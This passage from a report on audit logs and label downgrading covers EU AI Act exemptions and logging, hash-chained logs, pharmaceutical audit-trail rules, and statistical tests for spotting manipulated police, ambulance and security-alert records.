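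Under Article 6, a provider may decide that a system on this list is not high-risk after all. The system must not pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
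- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or work performance.

Suppose a company sells two programs to an ambulance service. One transcribes a caller's speech and fills in the address, which is probably a narrow procedural task. The other recommends whether to classify the call as Category 2 or Category 3. The exemption would be very hard to justify for the second program because it influences how long a patient waits, even if a dispatcher confirms each recommendation. A busy dispatcher may accept nearly all of them, just as an analyst may accept whatever an AI system decides about a security alert.

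The boundary is harder to draw if the first program also highlights phrases such as "chest pain". The provider could describe this as preparation for the dispatcher's assessment. But if dispatchers come to rely on the highlighting, and the program often misses phrases that suggest a stroke, it affects the outcome much as a recommended category would. An auditor should therefore look at how people use a system as well as how the provider describes it.

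A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into use, and must give it to national authorities if they ask. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database, with the condition it relies on and a short summary of its reasons. If an authority has good reason to think the provider chose the wrong category, it can investigate and order the provider to meet the high-risk duties. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those duties.

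The registration duty is the part most likely to change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing it for exempted systems but keeping the written assessment. The same package of amendments would postpone the high-risk rules. Lawmakers negotiated the package in 2026, so before treating a missing database entry as a breach, an auditor has to check whether the amended Act still requires registration and, if so, from what date.

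Registration matters more for finding systems that nobody suspects than for investigating ones an authority already suspects, since the authority can demand the written assessment anyway. With a public register, a patients' group could notice that a program used for emergency calls had claimed to perform only a narrow procedural task, and ask the ambulance service what it does. Even under the 2024 rules, entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

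## What an audit log must record

A company that claims an exemption from the EU's high-risk rules must at least write down its reasons, but Washington's police had no such requirement for changing the offence on a crime report. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General reported in July 2026 that authorised users of the department's records system, Mark43, could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval or notice to the officer who wrote it.

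Staff needed to edit reports to correct details for the FBI. Mark43 logged who opened and edited each report, but no unit routinely read the logs, and the department had never written down which jobs should have which editing rights. A supervisor who felt pressure to lower the crime figures could therefore have changed a label with little risk that anyone would notice.

Supervisors could also return a report to the officer before approving it, and the system let them leave the explanation blank. In a sample of 107 returned reports, 13 (about 12%) had no explanation. These were requests for corrections, so the figure doesn't measure how often anyone lowered a label without giving a reason. It does suggest that busy people will skip an optional explanation even when a colleague needs it.

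The department restricted some editing rights in April 2026. In July it was still waiting for the vendor's final recommendations on a permanent fix.

### The fields a log needs

An auditor needs the old label, the new one and the evidence available at the time to judge whether the new label fitted the facts. A link to a live record isn't enough, because the record may change or disappear. To judge whether the reason was proper, the auditor also needs to know who made the change, in what role, when and why, and who approved it.

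The log should also record which version of the rule applied, because someone may edit or delete a rule after it has changed a label, as with Datadog's severity rules. Finally, it should record the response deadline and the actual response.

If a program changed the label, the entry should identify the program's version, the AI model it used and its instructions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. If an analyst accepts a program's recommendation to close an alert, the log should therefore record the recommendation and the decision separately. It should also record how long the analyst took to decide, because a two-second check probably added little.

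### One case in six lines

A log of the payroll alert might look like this. The company's rule gives a high label to any login from an unexpected country that copies more than 1,000 files.

| Line | Time | Who and role | Label | Evidence and reason | Approver | Rule version | Respond by | Response given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun 02:10 | Detection program | None → high | Login from abroad; 4,000 files copied | Not needed | 7 | Sun 03:10 | Paged the on-call analyst |
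| 2 | Sun 02:40 | Analyst A, on call | High | Opened the login records | Not needed | 7 | Sun 03:10 | None yet |
| 3 | Sun 03:05 | Analyst A, on call | High → low | Travel booking attached; "clerk is travelling" | None | 7 | Day 30 | None |
| 4 | Mon 09:10 | Shift lead B | Low → high | Same booking; the trip ended on Thursday | Not needed | 7 | Mon 10:10 | None yet |
| 5 | Mon 09:25 | Shift lead B | High | Login still active | Not needed | 7 | Mon 10:10 | Locked the account, saved the login records |
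| 6 | Mon 09:40 | Shift lead B | High | Payroll manager saw the clerk in the office on Friday | Not needed | 7 | Mon 10:10 | Told the payroll manager |

A reader can't tell from the log whether Analyst A misread the dates or just wanted to stop the clock. But because the log includes the booking, the shift lead could see that the label was wrong. The log also shows that the account stayed open for 30 hours and 15 minutes after the first deadline. Omitting any of these fields would hide something important from the reader.

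| Missing field | What a reader couldn't tell |
|---|---|
| Old label | That the alert had ever been high |
| New label | That line 3 weakened the response, instead of just adding a note about a trip |
| Evidence | That the trip ended before the login |
| Person or program | Whether the same analyst had lowered other alerts on similar grounds |
| Role | Whether the person had authority to lower a high alert |
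| Time | That the change came five minutes before the deadline |
| Reason | Which fact the analyst relied on, and so what to check |
| Approver | That nobody else had agreed to the change |
| Rule version | Whether 4,000 files counted as high that night |
| Deadline | That the change turned five remaining minutes into 30 days |
| Response given | That nobody locked the account until Monday |

Lines 2, 5 and 6 are useful even though they don't change the label, because an auditor with a log of only changes can't compare the alerts an analyst lowered with those the analyst examined and left unchanged.

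### Changes that a case log misses

A case log doesn't show changes to the labelling rules, such as a higher limit on copied files, so the company needs a second log that records each rule's old and new wording, the reason for the change, the approver and the date. The company should also estimate the effect of each change, for example by running last month's alerts through both versions of the rule. If the old version labels 40 alerts high and the new one labels 12, the entry should state that 28 alerts would have lost their one-hour response.

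The same log should include suppression rules, each with an owner, an expiry date and a running count of the alarms it has hidden. It should also record changes to the scale itself, such as the easing of England's ambulance target. An auditor comparing results from years before and after a change needs the dated text of both the old and new standards.

Industrial plants already review many such changes one at a time through a process called management of change. In 2025, PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectors, published a draft revision of *Annex 11*, the EU's rules for computer systems in medicine factories. The draft would have reviewers assess the combined effect of several changes, including changes in other systems, and check the actual settings for undocumented changes. Such a review could catch a limit that had risen from 1,000 files to 5,000 in small steps.

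A case log also can't show a case that nobody opened, or reveal that someone recorded two cases as one. Washington's three burglaries nearly became a single case. One remedy is to number alerts at the source and compare the totals. If a sensor has sent alerts 1 to 500 and the case system holds 497, someone should look for the other three.

Washington's police declined to make a similar comparison between emergency calls and crime reports, partly because call operators don't use legal categories. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General replied that it wanted to find calls missing from the crime reports, and wouldn't treat a difference between the operator's category and the final offence as an error. This is a good answer, because a reviewer can look for a missing report without deciding what offence it should name. Many calls rightly lead to no report, though, so someone would have to examine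 a sample.

### How to reveal later edits

An administrator who can edit the log could backdate line 3 to 02:45 and hide how close it came to the deadline. The company can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same code.

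The software links the log entries as follows:

1. It calculates a hash of line 1.
2. It joins line 2 to the hash of line 1 and calculates a hash of both together.
3. It does the same for every later line, each time including the previous hash.
4. At set times, the company sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as an external auditor, who keeps it with the date.

In symbols, with H for the hash function and + for joining two pieces of text, the hash of line n is

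hₙ = H(lineₙ + hₙ₋₁)

To check the log, the auditor repeats the calculation from line 1 and compares the final result with the hash the company sent. With invented codes shortened to four characters, an edit to line 3 might have this effect:

| Line | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | 7e90 | 7e90 |
| 3 | c2d8 | 51fb |
| 4 | 09b3 | e674 |
| 5 | f615 | 2a0d |
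| 6 | 83ae | b92c |

An administrator could replace all the stored hashes to make the edited log consistent. But the auditor would still hold 83ae for line 6, while the edited log would have b92c. The mismatch would prove that the log had changed, though the auditor would need a backup copy to find out which line was different.

The protection starts only when the hash leaves the company. If the company sends a hash at midnight each day, someone has almost 21 hours to rewrite an entry made at 03:05. Sending a hash every few minutes would shorten that period with little extra work.

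The draft Annex 11 applies the same idea more simply. When someone signs on paper for an electronic record, the factory can print the record's hash on the signature page. If anyone later changes the record, its hash will no longer match the one on the signed page.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If Analyst A had typed "clerk confirmed the trip by phone" without calling anyone, the chain would preserve the lie. Even an honest entry can be wrong. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting* describes community members' accounts of callers who report a gun that isn't there so that police will come faster. A call taker who believes them will accurately record a false report. An auditor can check entries against evidence that software attaches automatically, such as a phone record.

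### What existing rules require

Drug makers have worked under audit-log rules for decades, because a factory could otherwise change a failed test result to a pass. The US rule, section 11.10(e) of 21 CFR Part 11 (eCFR, *Controls for closed systems*), requires a computer to record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. The change must not obscure what was there before, and the company must keep the log for at least as long as the record itself. The rule doesn't require the log to include a reason for the change or the name of an approver.

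Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls this requirement one of the most under-implemented for such systems, although it has been in force since 1997. Enforcement may partly explain this. Zwetkow (2015), in *Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, describes guidance in which the US drug regulator said it would use discretion in enforcing parts of Part 11, including those on audit trails. Companies still had to follow other rules on documenting dates and preserving earlier entries.

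The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the EU's current guidance for medicine factories, calls for two things that Washington's police lacked: a documented reason for each change or deletion, and regular review of the log. However, it lets a company decide from a risk assessment whether to build an automatic log at all.

The draft revision is much stricter. The log would have to show who made each change, the old and new values, the time and the reason, and no user could edit the log. Someone not directly involved in the work would review it, normally before the factory released the batch of medicine. For each alarm, the log would also show when it sounded, when someone acknowledged it, that person's name and role, and any comment. Reviewers would check whether staff had responded in time and taken appropriate action. This part of the draft is the closest to the deadline and response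 fields in the payroll log.

The draft isn't in force. It had received about 2,900 comments by April 2026, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission.

US federal agencies follow NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Its basic audit record covers the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. The catalogue also requires agencies to protect their logs and review them at intervals they choose. The basic record doesn't have to include the reason for an action, because these controls are mainly meant to catch intruders and misuse, not poor judgement by authorised staff.

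Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. A program that recommends ambulance categories could therefore meet the general logging duty without recording why a dispatcher changed its recommendation.

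The duty doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency call triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

| Rule | Reason for a change | Regular review of the log | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
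| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Annex 11 (2011) | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| Annex 11 (draft) | Expected | Expected, by someone not directly involved | No |
| NIST's audit controls | Not in the basic record | Required | Yes, for US federal systems |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Not required | Not set by this article | From December 2027 |

Washington's police might have satisfied the American drug rule's clause on audit trails if their Mark43 logs kept the old offence as well as the new one. They would have failed the European rule's clause because it requires someone to review the logs, and nobody did.

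### Chicago's missing arrival times

Even a log with all the right fields can be useless if people leave them empty. Chicago's Office of Inspector General tried to find out whether police answered emergency calls more slowly in some parts of the city than in others, but couldn't because too many arrival times were missing. The office's *OIG Finds Missing Data Prevents Accurate Assessment of Police Response Times* reports that police recorded an arrival time for only 49.3% of the 6.5 million calls to which dispatchers sent them from 2017 to 2021.

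When someone calls for help in Chicago, a call taker chooses one of more than 350 event types, and software sets the priority from that type. The dispatcher has 10 minutes to assign police to a Priority 1 or 2 call and 60 minutes for Priority 3. Someone can change the event type later. If the database keeps only the final type, a Priority 2 call that waits 40 minutes and then moves to Priority 3 will appear to have met its deadline.

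| Priority | Calls with a recorded arrival time |
|---|---|
| 0: police or fire crew needs emergency help | 71% |
| 1: immediate dispatch | 59% |
| 2: rapid dispatch | 52% |
| 3: routine dispatch | 38% |

The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that officers and dispatchers recorded arrivals more often on urgent calls, although city agencies suggested that officers were too busy with emergencies to update their status. The higher rate for Priority 0 calls is partly because dispatchers entered 15.3% of the recorded arrival times, compared with 3.4% for other calls.

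Suppose police answer 100 Priority 1 calls and record an arrival time for 59. They arrive within ten minutes on 50 of those 59, so the city reports that 85% of arrivals were on time. If police were late to all 41 calls with no recorded arrival time, the true figure would be 50%. If they were on time to all 41, it would be 91%. Two districts could therefore both report 85% when their true figures differed by 41 percentage points.

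A consultant's study of 2024 calls found that the median response time for the most urgent calls from the public was 7.8 minutes in one district and 18.8 in another. Only 56.6% of all calls that year had a recorded arrival time, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The inspector general's earlier review found no geographic pattern in the missing times beyond what priority explained, which is somewhat reassuring.

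The design of the screen in police cars probably explains many of the gaps. A new assignment covered almost the whole screen until officers acknowledged it, and 79.5% of calls had an acknowledgement time. To record their arrival, officers had to press a small button, which they could ignore. Every call had a finish time, because dispatchers couldn't give a unit its next job until someone had entered that time. A company that wants a reason for every downgrade could similarly keep the new label from taking effect until someone enters a reason. People may then type anything just to get past this step, so software should fill in whatever it can, such as the time.

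Chicago has been slow to fix the gaps in its police arrival times. In 2021 it settled a lawsuit that alleged discriminatory police deployment, and promised its best efforts to record arrival times for 70% of calls within a year and 80% within three. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) found that the share had reached only 59.6% in 2025. The police still hadn't audited the data for completeness, and said audits connected to a court-ordered reform agreement had taken priority.

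A new dispatch system is supposed to record arrivals automatically. The city expected it in March 2024, then in autumn 2026. In July 2026, a working group still had to settle how close officers must be to count as having arrived. A larger distance will make recorded response times shorter even if police drive no faster, so the city should log that distance and every change to it.

### Who can read and edit the log

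Nobody should edit an entry, even to correct a mistake. Whoever finds a mistake should add a new line that identifies it, so that both versions remain. The administrator who can change the software's settings shouldn't be someone whose work the log measures. Guidance for laboratories on the Danish Medicines Agency's website excludes anyone with a direct interest in the data, such as a study director, from this role. The log should also record when an administrator switches it off.

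Each person also needs their own account. If everyone on the night shift logs in as "analyst", the name in line 3 doesn't identify who acted. The draft Annex 11 treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only, and would have managers regularly confirm that each employee still needs access. Washington's police had no formal process for adjusting access when people changed jobs.

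More people should be able to read the log than change its settings. The analyst who chose the first label should get a message when someone lowers it, because that analyst may know why the change is wrong. Reviewers outside the team need access to every entry. Staff should be able to read the entries about their own decisions, so they can correct an unfair account before a manager relies on it.

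### Privacy and cost

An audit log can contain a patient's diagnosis, a crime victim's address or a private conversation with a chatbot. Washington's police give commanders daily reports with victims' names and exact locations, and give the public citywide totals. An audit log can similarly limit access to private details by holding a short description of the evidence and a reference to a restricted file.

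Keeping personal information in a separate file also helps if the law requires the company to delete it. Removing a name from inside a hash chain would break the chain, but deleting the file leaves the chain intact. The log should contain a hash of the file so an auditor can check that nobody altered it before deletion. The software should add a long random number to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone could hash likely names or phone numbers and look for a match.

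Nobody can check whether the evidence supported the label once the file is deleted, so the company has to audit a case before then. The payroll company deletes login records before the deadline for reviewing a low alert, so it should save the relevant records whenever someone downgrades a high alert.

Storing an audit log is cheap, but the staff time needed to fill it in costs much more. At 1,000 characters an entry, the 2.6 million alarms that the San Francisco hospital's monitors produced in a month would take up about 2.6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Those monitors made 187 audible alarms per bed per day. If nurses spent ten seconds explaining each one, they would spend about an hour a day on every two beds, and the explanations would probably become meaningless within a week.

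The log should therefore record times, settings and rule versions automatically, and people should have to give a reason only when they weaken an important response. The draft Annex 11 similarly calls for a comment only when someone acknowledges a critical alarm. A hospital could ask for a reason when a nurse switches off a crisis alarm or widens its limits.

Reading the log also takes time. An auditor who spent one minute on each of the 10,098 alarms in the detector example would need 168 hours. According to the draft, reading every entry may not be effective, and reviewers should concentrate on the greatest risks, especially the reasons for changes. A security team might read every downgrade from critical or high, take a random sample of the rest, and use statistical tests to decide where to look more closely.

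## Statistical signs of downgrading in the log

A security team with a complete log can count its downgrades in seconds, then read the ones that form an odd pattern. Washington's police couldn't have done this for crime reports. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that the department didn't systematically track rejected reports, corrected labels or recurring errors.

Suppose 20 analysts at a security centre handle 10,000 alerts in one month, downgrading 400 and upgrading 100. This table counts the alerts by first and final label.

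| First label | Ended critical | Ended high | Ended medium | Ended low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 200 |
| High | 5 | 1,125 | 110 | 60 | 1,300 |
| Medium | 3 | 24 | 3,273 | 200 | 3,500 |
| Low | 1 | 12 | 55 | 4,932 | 5,000 |
| Total | 179 | 1,181 | 3,444 | 5,196 | 10,000 |

The low group gained 264 alerts that were downgraded and lost 68 that were upgraded, but a manager who saw only the totals would know only that it grew from 5,000 to 5,196.

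A log can show four downgrades for every upgrade without any improper downgrading. Most alarms about rare threats are false, so many downgrades are expected. Analysts may also barely read the 5,000 alerts that start at the low response level, so they find few that deserve an upgrade.

New York's crime figures, by contrast, tend to rise after they are first announced. Vital City (2026), a publication on urban policy, compared the police department's first announcement of each month's major crimes with later versions. All 95 monthly totals from 2018 to November 2025 later rose, by 2.7% on average. Some upgrades reflect new facts rather than earlier mistakes. An assault becomes a murder if the victim dies, and a minor assault becomes a felony if the hospital finds a broken jaw. But officers and precinct commanders also have reasons to choose a milder label first, and the department's auditors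 mostly correct labels that are too low. The balance of upgrades and downgrades therefore depends heavily on who sets the first label and who checks it.

The alerts downgraded to low from critical or high are a better place to start. The table shows four from critical and 60 from high, and a reviewer could probably read all 64 in a day.

### Comparing analysts

Across the centre, analysts downgraded 4% of alerts. One analyst downgraded 60 out of 500, where the 4% rate predicts 20. Such counts vary by chance, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of that variation. For n alerts and a downgrade rate of p, it is

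√(np(1 − p)) = √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4

The analyst made 40 more downgrades than predicted, a gap of about nine standard deviations. A gap of even three standard deviations above the prediction would occur by chance only about one time in 700. The 4% rate includes this analyst's own downgrades. The other analysts downgraded 340 of 9,500 alerts, or 3.6%, and against that rate the gap is about ten standard deviations.

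Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the analyst may have received a different mix of alerts. Suppose 1,000 of the month's alerts were logins from abroad, and analysts downgraded 220 of them (22%), mostly because the account holder was travelling. They downgraded 180 of the other 9,000 (2%). To adjust for the mix, an auditor multiplies each rate by the number of alerts of that type the analyst handled, then adds the results to get the expected number of downgrades.

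| Foreign logins handled | Other alerts handled | Downgrades predicted | How far 60 is above the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 20 | 9.6 standard deviations |
| 100 | 400 | 30 | 6.0 standard deviations |
| 250 | 250 | 60 | 0 |

If the analyst works nights and gets most of the foreign logins, 60 downgrades may be exactly what the auditor should expect.

This adjustment can also hide a real problem. If one analyst handles nearly all the foreign logins, the centre's downgrade rate for them is essentially that analyst's own rate, so the prediction will match it however many the analyst wrongly lowers. The auditor should adjust only for facts the analyst can't change, because someone who can retag ordinary alerts as foreign logins could make a high downgrade rate look normal.

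The calculation treats each alert as a separate decision. If a faulty scanner raises 45 identical alerts and the analyst lowers them all with one click, the log will contain 45 downgrades for one decision. The auditor should group such alerts before counting.

Police in Washington plan to build dashboards that track rejected reports, common errors and the staff most often involved in them. Unless the dashboards adjust for workload and type of crime, an officer who writes unusually many difficult reports could top the list without being careless.

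### Comparing times

The times in the log can reveal deadline pressure. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 400 downgraded alerts had a 60-minute deadline. If analysts had spread their downgrades evenly over the hour, a sixth of them, or about 67, would have come in the last ten minutes. The log shows 120 in those ten minutes. The standard deviation is √(400 × 1/6 × 5/6) ≈ 7.5, so the excess is about seven standard deviations.

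But an even spread may be the wrong baseline. Investigations take time, and if the software puts the most urgent alerts at the top of the queue, analysts will finish most of their work close to the deadline. On the other hand, they may clear obvious false alarms in the first few minutes, in which case 67 is too high.

The alerts that analysts examined and left unchanged provide a better baseline. If analysts finished 28% of those in the last ten minutes, we would expect 112 of 400 downgrades to fall there too, and the observed 120 is unremarkable. If they finished only 12% of them that late, we would expect 48, and 120 is about 11 standard deviations higher.

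The centre could shorten the deadline to 45 minutes to test whether it affects when analysts lower alerts. If downgrades then began to bunch just before 45 minutes, it almost certainly does. Those downgrades might still be correct, because deadlines also prompt people to finish honest work. To check, the auditor could read some late downgrades and some early ones, and compare how often they have good evidence attached.

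### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

In the early 2000s, ambulance services in England had a target of reaching 75% of Category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 to 2005 this target counted heavily towards each service's public star rating, and chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how health inspectors checked the reported times.

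When response times are recorded accurately, a graph of them shows the number of calls falling unevenly as the times get longer, with no obvious jump at eight minutes. Some services had a bulge or spike just before eight minutes and a sharp drop just after. At one service, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. A later analysis found manual corrections of this kind at about a third of services.

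To test for a drop, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00. They extended the line to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the number recorded. In most cases where they judged the drop significant, the recorded number lay outside the range that should contain 95% of results.

Suppose a service records 106, 104, 102 and 100 calls in the four quarter-minutes before eight minutes. The line falls by two each time, so it predicts 98, 96, 94 and 92 calls in the next four, or 380 in total. If the service recorded only 290, there are two likely explanations:

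- Staff changed late times to just under eight minutes. If they spread these evenly over the minute before the target, they altered only about 45 records, because each one raises the prediction by one and lowers the later count by one.
- Staff moved late calls out of Category A. They would have had to move about 90, because these calls leave the graph without adding to the minute before the target.

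A spike just before eight minutes supports the first explanation. A gap after it with no spike supports the second.

Some spikes have causes other than downgrading. One service had a spike at every whole minute because staff had entered many of the times by hand, to the nearest minute. The inspectors attributed this to poor record-keeping.

The altered times also exaggerated the improvement less than a reader might infer from the graphs. The inspectors estimated that the corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, while results had improved by up to 20% since 1999, so most of the progress at the most improved services was probably real.

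Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled by how calls were labelled. Each service decided what counted as Category A, and the share of emergency calls with that label varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms chose the category according to whether a crew could arrive in time, or changed it after the job. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. But in 2006 a government audit found that six of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's category afterwards to fit the response time.

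Being caught didn't always stop the practice. Auditors reported in 2007 that control room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 Category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

### Other clusters below a threshold

Staff who hurry to meet a target can create a genuine cluster just before it. To distinguish real speed from altered records, an auditor can look at events that the target shouldn't affect. CHKS, a company that analyses hospital data, examined how long patients spent in emergency departments with a four-hour target. It found more than 300 deaths recorded in the 239th minute and fewer than 25 in the 241st. A target shouldn't affect when patients die, so CHKS suspected the way staff recorded the times. Staff may have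 entered the time when they moved the body, in which case the figures would be misleading but not necessarily fraudulent.

Staff can also meet a target by moving the patient. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *ED time based targets* describes a New Zealand study of four sites that found staff stopping the clock and moving patients to short-stay units or observation beds. The log might show an on-time departure in each case. A move to a short-stay bed may be proper care, so an auditor would have to check whether the patient needed it.

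The same test is useful wherever a person enters a number that determines the label. Suppose an industrial plant gives an alarm high priority if the operator has less than 10 minutes to respond. If engineers often estimate 10, 11 or 12 minutes but almost never 8 or 9, someone should check how they reached those figures. Rounding may explain the extra tens, but not the elevens and twelves.

The people behind a threat can also produce a cluster. A thief who learns that copying more than 1,000 files triggers a high label may stop at 990. The analyst isn't to blame for that cluster, but the company should still change the rule.

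### Slow drift

Suppose the centre's analysts downgrade 405 alerts next month, 410 the month after, and five more each month after that. Each month looks much like the one before. A control chart shows the trend by comparing every month with a fixed baseline. Here the baseline is 400 downgrades a month (4% of 10,000 alerts), with a standard deviation of 19.6. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, or 459, and the count passes it in month 12.

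A cumulative chart can detect the drift sooner. Each month, the auditor subtracts 410 from the number of downgrades and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. The extra ten, about half a standard deviation, allows for chance variation. The auditor investigates if the total exceeds 98, or five standard deviations.

| Month | Downgrades | Running total | Which chart gives a signal |
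|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 410 | 0 | Neither |
| 4 | 420 | 15 | Neither |
| 6 | 430 | 50 | Neither |
| 8 | 440 | 105 | Cumulative |
| 12 | 460 | 275 | Both |

Random variation in a real log could make either signal appear some months earlier or later. If the number of alerts changes, the auditor also needs to recalculate the limits.

The baseline must not drift with the counts. If the centre used the average of the previous three months, each new count would be exactly ten above it, and the running total would stay at zero. NASA's staff made a similar mistake when they judged each new loss of foam by the losses they had already accepted.

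A control chart can show that something changed, but not why. Under five successive New York police commissioners, monthly crime totals rose by an average of 1.9% to 2.7% after publication, and by 4.7% under the next, Jessica Tisch. The average revision to subway crime totals was 2.2% from 2018 to 2022 and 11.2% for the months of 2025 that Vital City analysed. Auditors may have started checking subway reports more closely, officers new to subway patrols may have made more mistakes, or commanders may have pressed for milder labels. Vital City couldn't tell from the data which of these had happened.

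There is some evidence of pressure. In March 2025 the department removed a subway captain from his command after an internal audit found he had allegedly directed subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify complaints. The department said the misclassified reports hadn't significantly affected his district's totals, so his case can't explain much of the citywide change.

The police announced a 15.1% fall in subway crime for February 2025, based on 135 crimes. Later revisions, whatever their cause, raised the count to 162, which turned the fall into a slight rise.

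### Allowing for many tests

An auditor who tests 20 analysts every month makes 240 comparisons a year. If the auditor flags anyone more than two standard deviations above the prediction, luck will produce five or six flags a year even if every analyst is honest.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false flag by the number of tests. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, the auditor allows each test a risk of 0.05 / 240, or one in 4,800, which raises the cut-off to about 3.5 standard deviations. The analyst with 60 downgrades and the cluster before the deadline are both still far above it, but the correction does not fix a bad baseline.

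The stricter cut-off also makes smaller problems easier to miss. An analyst with 500 alerts a month could wrongly downgrade 15 extra alerts every month and still have a monthly total of 35 downgrades, just under the limit. The auditor should therefore also test the whole year. Over 6,000 alerts, those 180 extra downgrades would put the total about 12 standard deviations above the prediction.

Choosing the tests before looking at the data helps, because someone who tries enough combinations of analyst, weekday and alert type will eventually find a striking one by chance. Even a strong result only justifies reading the analyst's cases, because it doesn't show whether any particular label was wrong.

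### Comparing labels with outside records

All of these tests use records that the people under review helped write. Records that someone else keeps are harder for them to influence.

Emergency calls are one such record, though Washington's police declined to compare them with crime reports because operators don't use legal categories. That objection is weaker if an auditor compares districts. One city agency takes the calls for all seven, so its operators' mistakes should affect each district in roughly the same way. Suppose every district gets 400 calls about break-ins. Six record a burglary after 30% of the calls, and the seventh after 15%. The seventh has 60 burglaries instead of the 120 expected at the others' rate, a gap of more than six standard deviations. That district may have more offices with faulty burglar alarms, so someone would still have to read a sample of its reports.

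Police and FBI figures are hard to compare directly. In 2025 Washington's public crime map had 126 homicides and the FBI's system had 116, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers both counts correct. The police count by the date of the report, while the FBI counts by the date of the crime and includes cases from other agencies.

The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, omits an offence from its analysis if a city's own count differs from the FBI's by 25%. According to *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data*, this check excluded the aggravated assault figures of 19 of 42 cities. It is unlikely that nearly half the cities were hiding assaults, so a large gap is weaker evidence of downgrading than a sudden change in the gap. But both counts start with police reports, so both may be wrong if an officer writes a misleading description.

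Hospital records are more independent. Washington has a public dashboard of gun injuries, built from emergency room data. Axios' *New tool tracks gun injuries at D.C. emergency rooms* (2023) reports 545 visits in the first five months of that year. An auditor can use the dashboard to check whether shootings that injure people are really falling. But it groups patients by where they live, so it is a poor guide to which police district a shooting happened in. It also doesn't help with Commander A's example, a shot that hit nobody, though sensors that detect the sound of gunfire might.

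Outside records could also help explain the rise in Washington's recorded assaults. The Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) lists 1,037 assaults with a dangerous weapon by 16 October, up from 733 a year earlier, while homicides fell from 112 to 81. Recorded assaults per homicide therefore almost doubled, from 6.5 to 12.8.

When Axios (2026) asked about the rise in August, the police mentioned new training in classifying crimes. But if officers had mainly stopped recording missed shots as endangerment, gun assaults should have risen fastest. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* found that gun assaults rose by 13% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all aggravated assaults. Emergency room records of stab wounds and other assault injuries would better show whether violence had increased.

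For software flaws, an auditor can compare severity ratings with which flaws attackers later exploit. Suppose a vendor rated 2,000 flaws medium from the start, and attackers exploited 20 of them, or 1%. The vendor also lowered 100 flaws from critical to medium, and attackers exploited four of those. If the 100 were like the other medium flaws, we would expect attackers to exploit one of them, and they would exploit four or more only about 2% of the time. The auditor can identify exploited flaws from CISA's public list, which the vendor doesn't control.

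This comparison has its own biases. Attackers prefer widely used products, so exploitation partly reflects popularity. They may also exploit fewer critical flaws because customers fix those first, and some attacks go unnoticed. Nor does a later attack prove that the vendor's score was wrong given what was known at the time.

### Downgrades that leave no pattern

If every analyst lowers 8% of alerts when 4% would be right, and has done so since the log began, none of them will stand out. The control chart won't signal either, because its baseline is already too high. Comparisons between districts have the same weakness. The uniform fall in Washington's recorded robberies, for example, doesn't rule out pressure on all seven districts.

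A change to the labelling rule can even make the figures look better. Suppose the centre raises the threshold for a high label, and 300 alerts a month that used to arrive as high now arrive as low. If analysts previously lowered 40 of those 300, the monthly total of downgrades falls from 400 to 360. The other 260 now get a weaker response than before, but they aren't counted as downgrades because nobody changed their labels.

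Wales similarly lowered its ambulance target for Category A calls after its service kept missing it, from 75% to 65% in April 2004 and to 60% a year later. As with England's easier Category 2 target, tests on individual calls wouldn't detect the change.

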